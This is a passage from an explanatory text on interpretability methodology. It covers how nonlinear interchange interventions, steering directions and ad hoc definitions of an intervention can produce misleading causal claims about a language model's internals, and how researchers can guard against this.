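A single direction may be too simple for some concepts, such as the days of the week arranged around a circle, so more flexible methods are worth trying. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how these methods can go wrong.

In a general form of interchange intervention, the researcher first writes down an algorithm that the model might be following, such as "work out which name is repeated, then choose the other". She then finds a reversible map from the activations to new coordinates, some of which stand for a variable in the algorithm. She swaps those coordinates between two runs, maps the result back to activations and runs the rest of the model. If the answers match the algorithm's, she concludes that the model implements it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is the case where the map is a rotation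 or something equally simple.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect match always exists between a network and any algorithm for its task, on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
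4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, because every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the exact input, like a lookup table. Because for each output some activation produces it, the map can then send the swapped coordinates to an activation that yields the answer the algorithm requires. The network only outputs an answer that the map has already computed.

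The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. The experiments suggest that it can often be learned. On the task of completing sentences with the right name, learned nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on held-out examples in Pythia models with random weights, which can't have been following any algorithm for the task because they were untrained. In the version with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map fitted almost perfectly at every training step, including those before the model began to learn the task at about step 3,000.

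If the map is restricted to linear functions, the test can fail again. On the names task, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own. In a small network that checks whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal, linear maps found the intermediate comparisons in the early layers but did much worse in the third. Flexible maps found them equally well in every layer, so they did not show where the network makes the comparisons.

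A linear map will miss a concept that the model uses if the model encodes it nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. Requiring a linear map doesn't rule out unfaithful interventions either, since the direction that Makelov and colleagues found in an MLP with random weights was linear.

Researchers can address this by running the same search on an untrained copy of the model. If the search succeeds there too, its score is not evidence of what the model learned in training. Researchers can also report accuracy for maps of different flexibility, so that readers can see how complex the map must be for the claim to hold.

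### Control over behaviour and variables in the model

A researcher can use a direction that reliably changes behaviour to control the model, but the direction is a variable in the model only if the model itself sets its value from the input and uses that value later.

Joshi and colleagues describe the gap using equivalence classes, which are sets of hypotheses that the experiments so far cannot distinguish. They give the analogy of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Testing the filings with a magnet reveals a difference that looking at them, weighing them and picking them up does not.

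Suppose a direction makes a chat model refuse more requests at every dose, leaves its general abilities intact and has a much larger effect than any control. The direction might represent that the request is harmful, that the user seems untrustworthy, or only that the reply should open with an apology. All three hypotheses predict more refusals, so measuring refusals more precisely won't distinguish them. The researcher needs an experiment for which their predictions differ. She could steer the model while asking it to rate how harmful a request is instead of answering it. The rating should rise if the direction represents harm, but there is no reason to expect a rise if the direction only favours apologies.

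Joshi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state the quantity they want to estimate, the kinds of edit they use, and the hypotheses they still couldn't tell apart afterwards. The data can also limit which concepts a method can recover. Joshi and colleagues discuss a type of sparse autoencoder trained on pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. Under its assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. But if the texts never change in sentiment without also changing in topic, it won't recover sentiment as a separate concept.

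Makelov and colleagues gave evidence for their residual-stream direction that goes beyond showing control. They checked which components write to it and found the heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified as signalling the position of the repeated name. They also computed, without using DAS, the direction to which the Name Mover heads' attention is most sensitive. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. Together, these results make it much more credible that the model writes the value in one place and reads it in another. Similar evidence for the plural direction would identify which components write the subject's number there and which later ones read it.

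Even this kind of evidence does not rule out some hypotheses, since there is always another experiment to try. A researcher can still make a definite claim by naming the alternatives she has ruled out.

### Discarding the edits that misbehave

The definition of an intervention can also make a claim impossible to test. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate this with a dialogue. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B. Sofia tells him that A causes B, and predicts that if he intervenes to set B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A changes as well. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A too, and asks him to be more careful. He eventually finds an action that sets B to 5 without affecting A, and she declares her prediction confirmed.

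Her prediction that A would stay the same could not have failed. If B had caused A, setting B to 5 would have changed A, and she would have dismissed every such attempt as an intervention on both A and B.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if an action counts as an intervention only when its results match the causal model's predictions for that intervention, every causal model that fits the undisturbed data will pass every experimental test. They also show that four requirements for matching actions to interventions, each of which seems desirable, together imply this circular interpretation.

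A researcher can make Sofia's mistake when she tests specificity. Suppose she claims that the model represents the subject's number separately from the object's. She tries 40 edits, and 34 of them change both numbers. She discards these as failed attempts to intervene on the subject's number, and reports that all six remaining edits left the object's number unchanged. That is true only because she discarded every edit that changed both, and she might have been left with six edits that passed even if the model mixed the two numbers thoroughly. Woodward's conditions for an ideal intervention can encourage this mistake, because they require the edit to affect the verb only through number, and judging whether it does takes some knowledge of the causal structure.

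Researchers can avoid this circularity by deciding what counts as the intervention without looking at its results. Jørgensen and colleagues analyse five non-circular ways of matching actions to interventions, and suggest that experimental protocols and background knowledge often restrict the matching in practice. A researcher editing a language model can fix the layer, position, direction, formula and dose in advance. If the object's number then changes, the result counts against her claim.

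She may still search for a specific edit if she then tests it on new sentences and on properties she didn't use to choose it, such as tense. She should also report the 34 failures, because they are evidence of how closely the two numbers are linked in the model at the sites she tried. The same caution applies to MDAS, because its good isolation scores partly reflect its training penalty. An attribute left out of training would give a more independent test.

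### Validation, identification and reliable control

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that "validation is not identification". In their terms, a dose-response curve, a selectivity ratio and a recovered share are all validation, because they describe what happened when the researcher intervened. Identification requires a reason to attribute that result to one mechanism rather than another, and the reason always rests on assumptions. Copying part of an activation assumes that the edit doesn't activate a dormant pathway. DAS assumes that the search finds an alignment that was already there. Removing a concept assumes that the edit removed all of it.

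One proposal is that every paper that makes a causal claim should list these assumptions, test at least one, and explain how its conclusions would change if an important one failed. This norm comes from econometrics, where authors usually have to say what justifies their causal conclusions.

Their evidence that the field neglects this is weaker than their argument. A single coder audited ten papers and found no dedicated section on such assumptions. A larger audit of 30 papers also found none, but its coders read only abstracts and basic details, so they were unlikely to find one in the main text. Depending on the coding rule, between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers presented a validation score as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions behind it. The argument doesn't depend on these counts, because the copying network and the untrained Pythia models are enough to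 show that an account of the mechanism can be wrong despite excellent scores.

Joshi and colleagues describe a pragmatic view that researchers should aim for measurable success on useful tasks instead of trying to explain behaviour through a model's internals. Fact editing is a good case for this view. ROME changes the weights of one MLP so that the model outputs a different fact. It often works in layers where the original fact doesn't seem to be stored, and Makelov and colleagues show that this can happen because such edits work through dormant pathways. They don't count that as a flaw, since the edit is meant to alter the model. But the edit's success doesn't show that the layer had stored the fact.

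Lin and Liu's proposal allows this because it applies only to papers that make causal claims. But "this vector makes the model politer" is also a causal claim, though a modest one. A controlled comparison of steered and unsteered answers can support it for the prompts tested, regardless of how the vector produces the effect. Joshi and colleagues' objection applies when a user relies on the vector in untested conditions.

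In the copying network, someone can use v to set the output correctly for every input. But if they infer that the network stores its input along v and delete h₃ as unnecessary, the output will always be 0.

For a deployed chatbot, testing under a wide range of realistic and adversarial conditions may matter more than knowing the mechanism. Grant and colleagues similarly think that large enough sets of test interventions will suffice for many practical projects.
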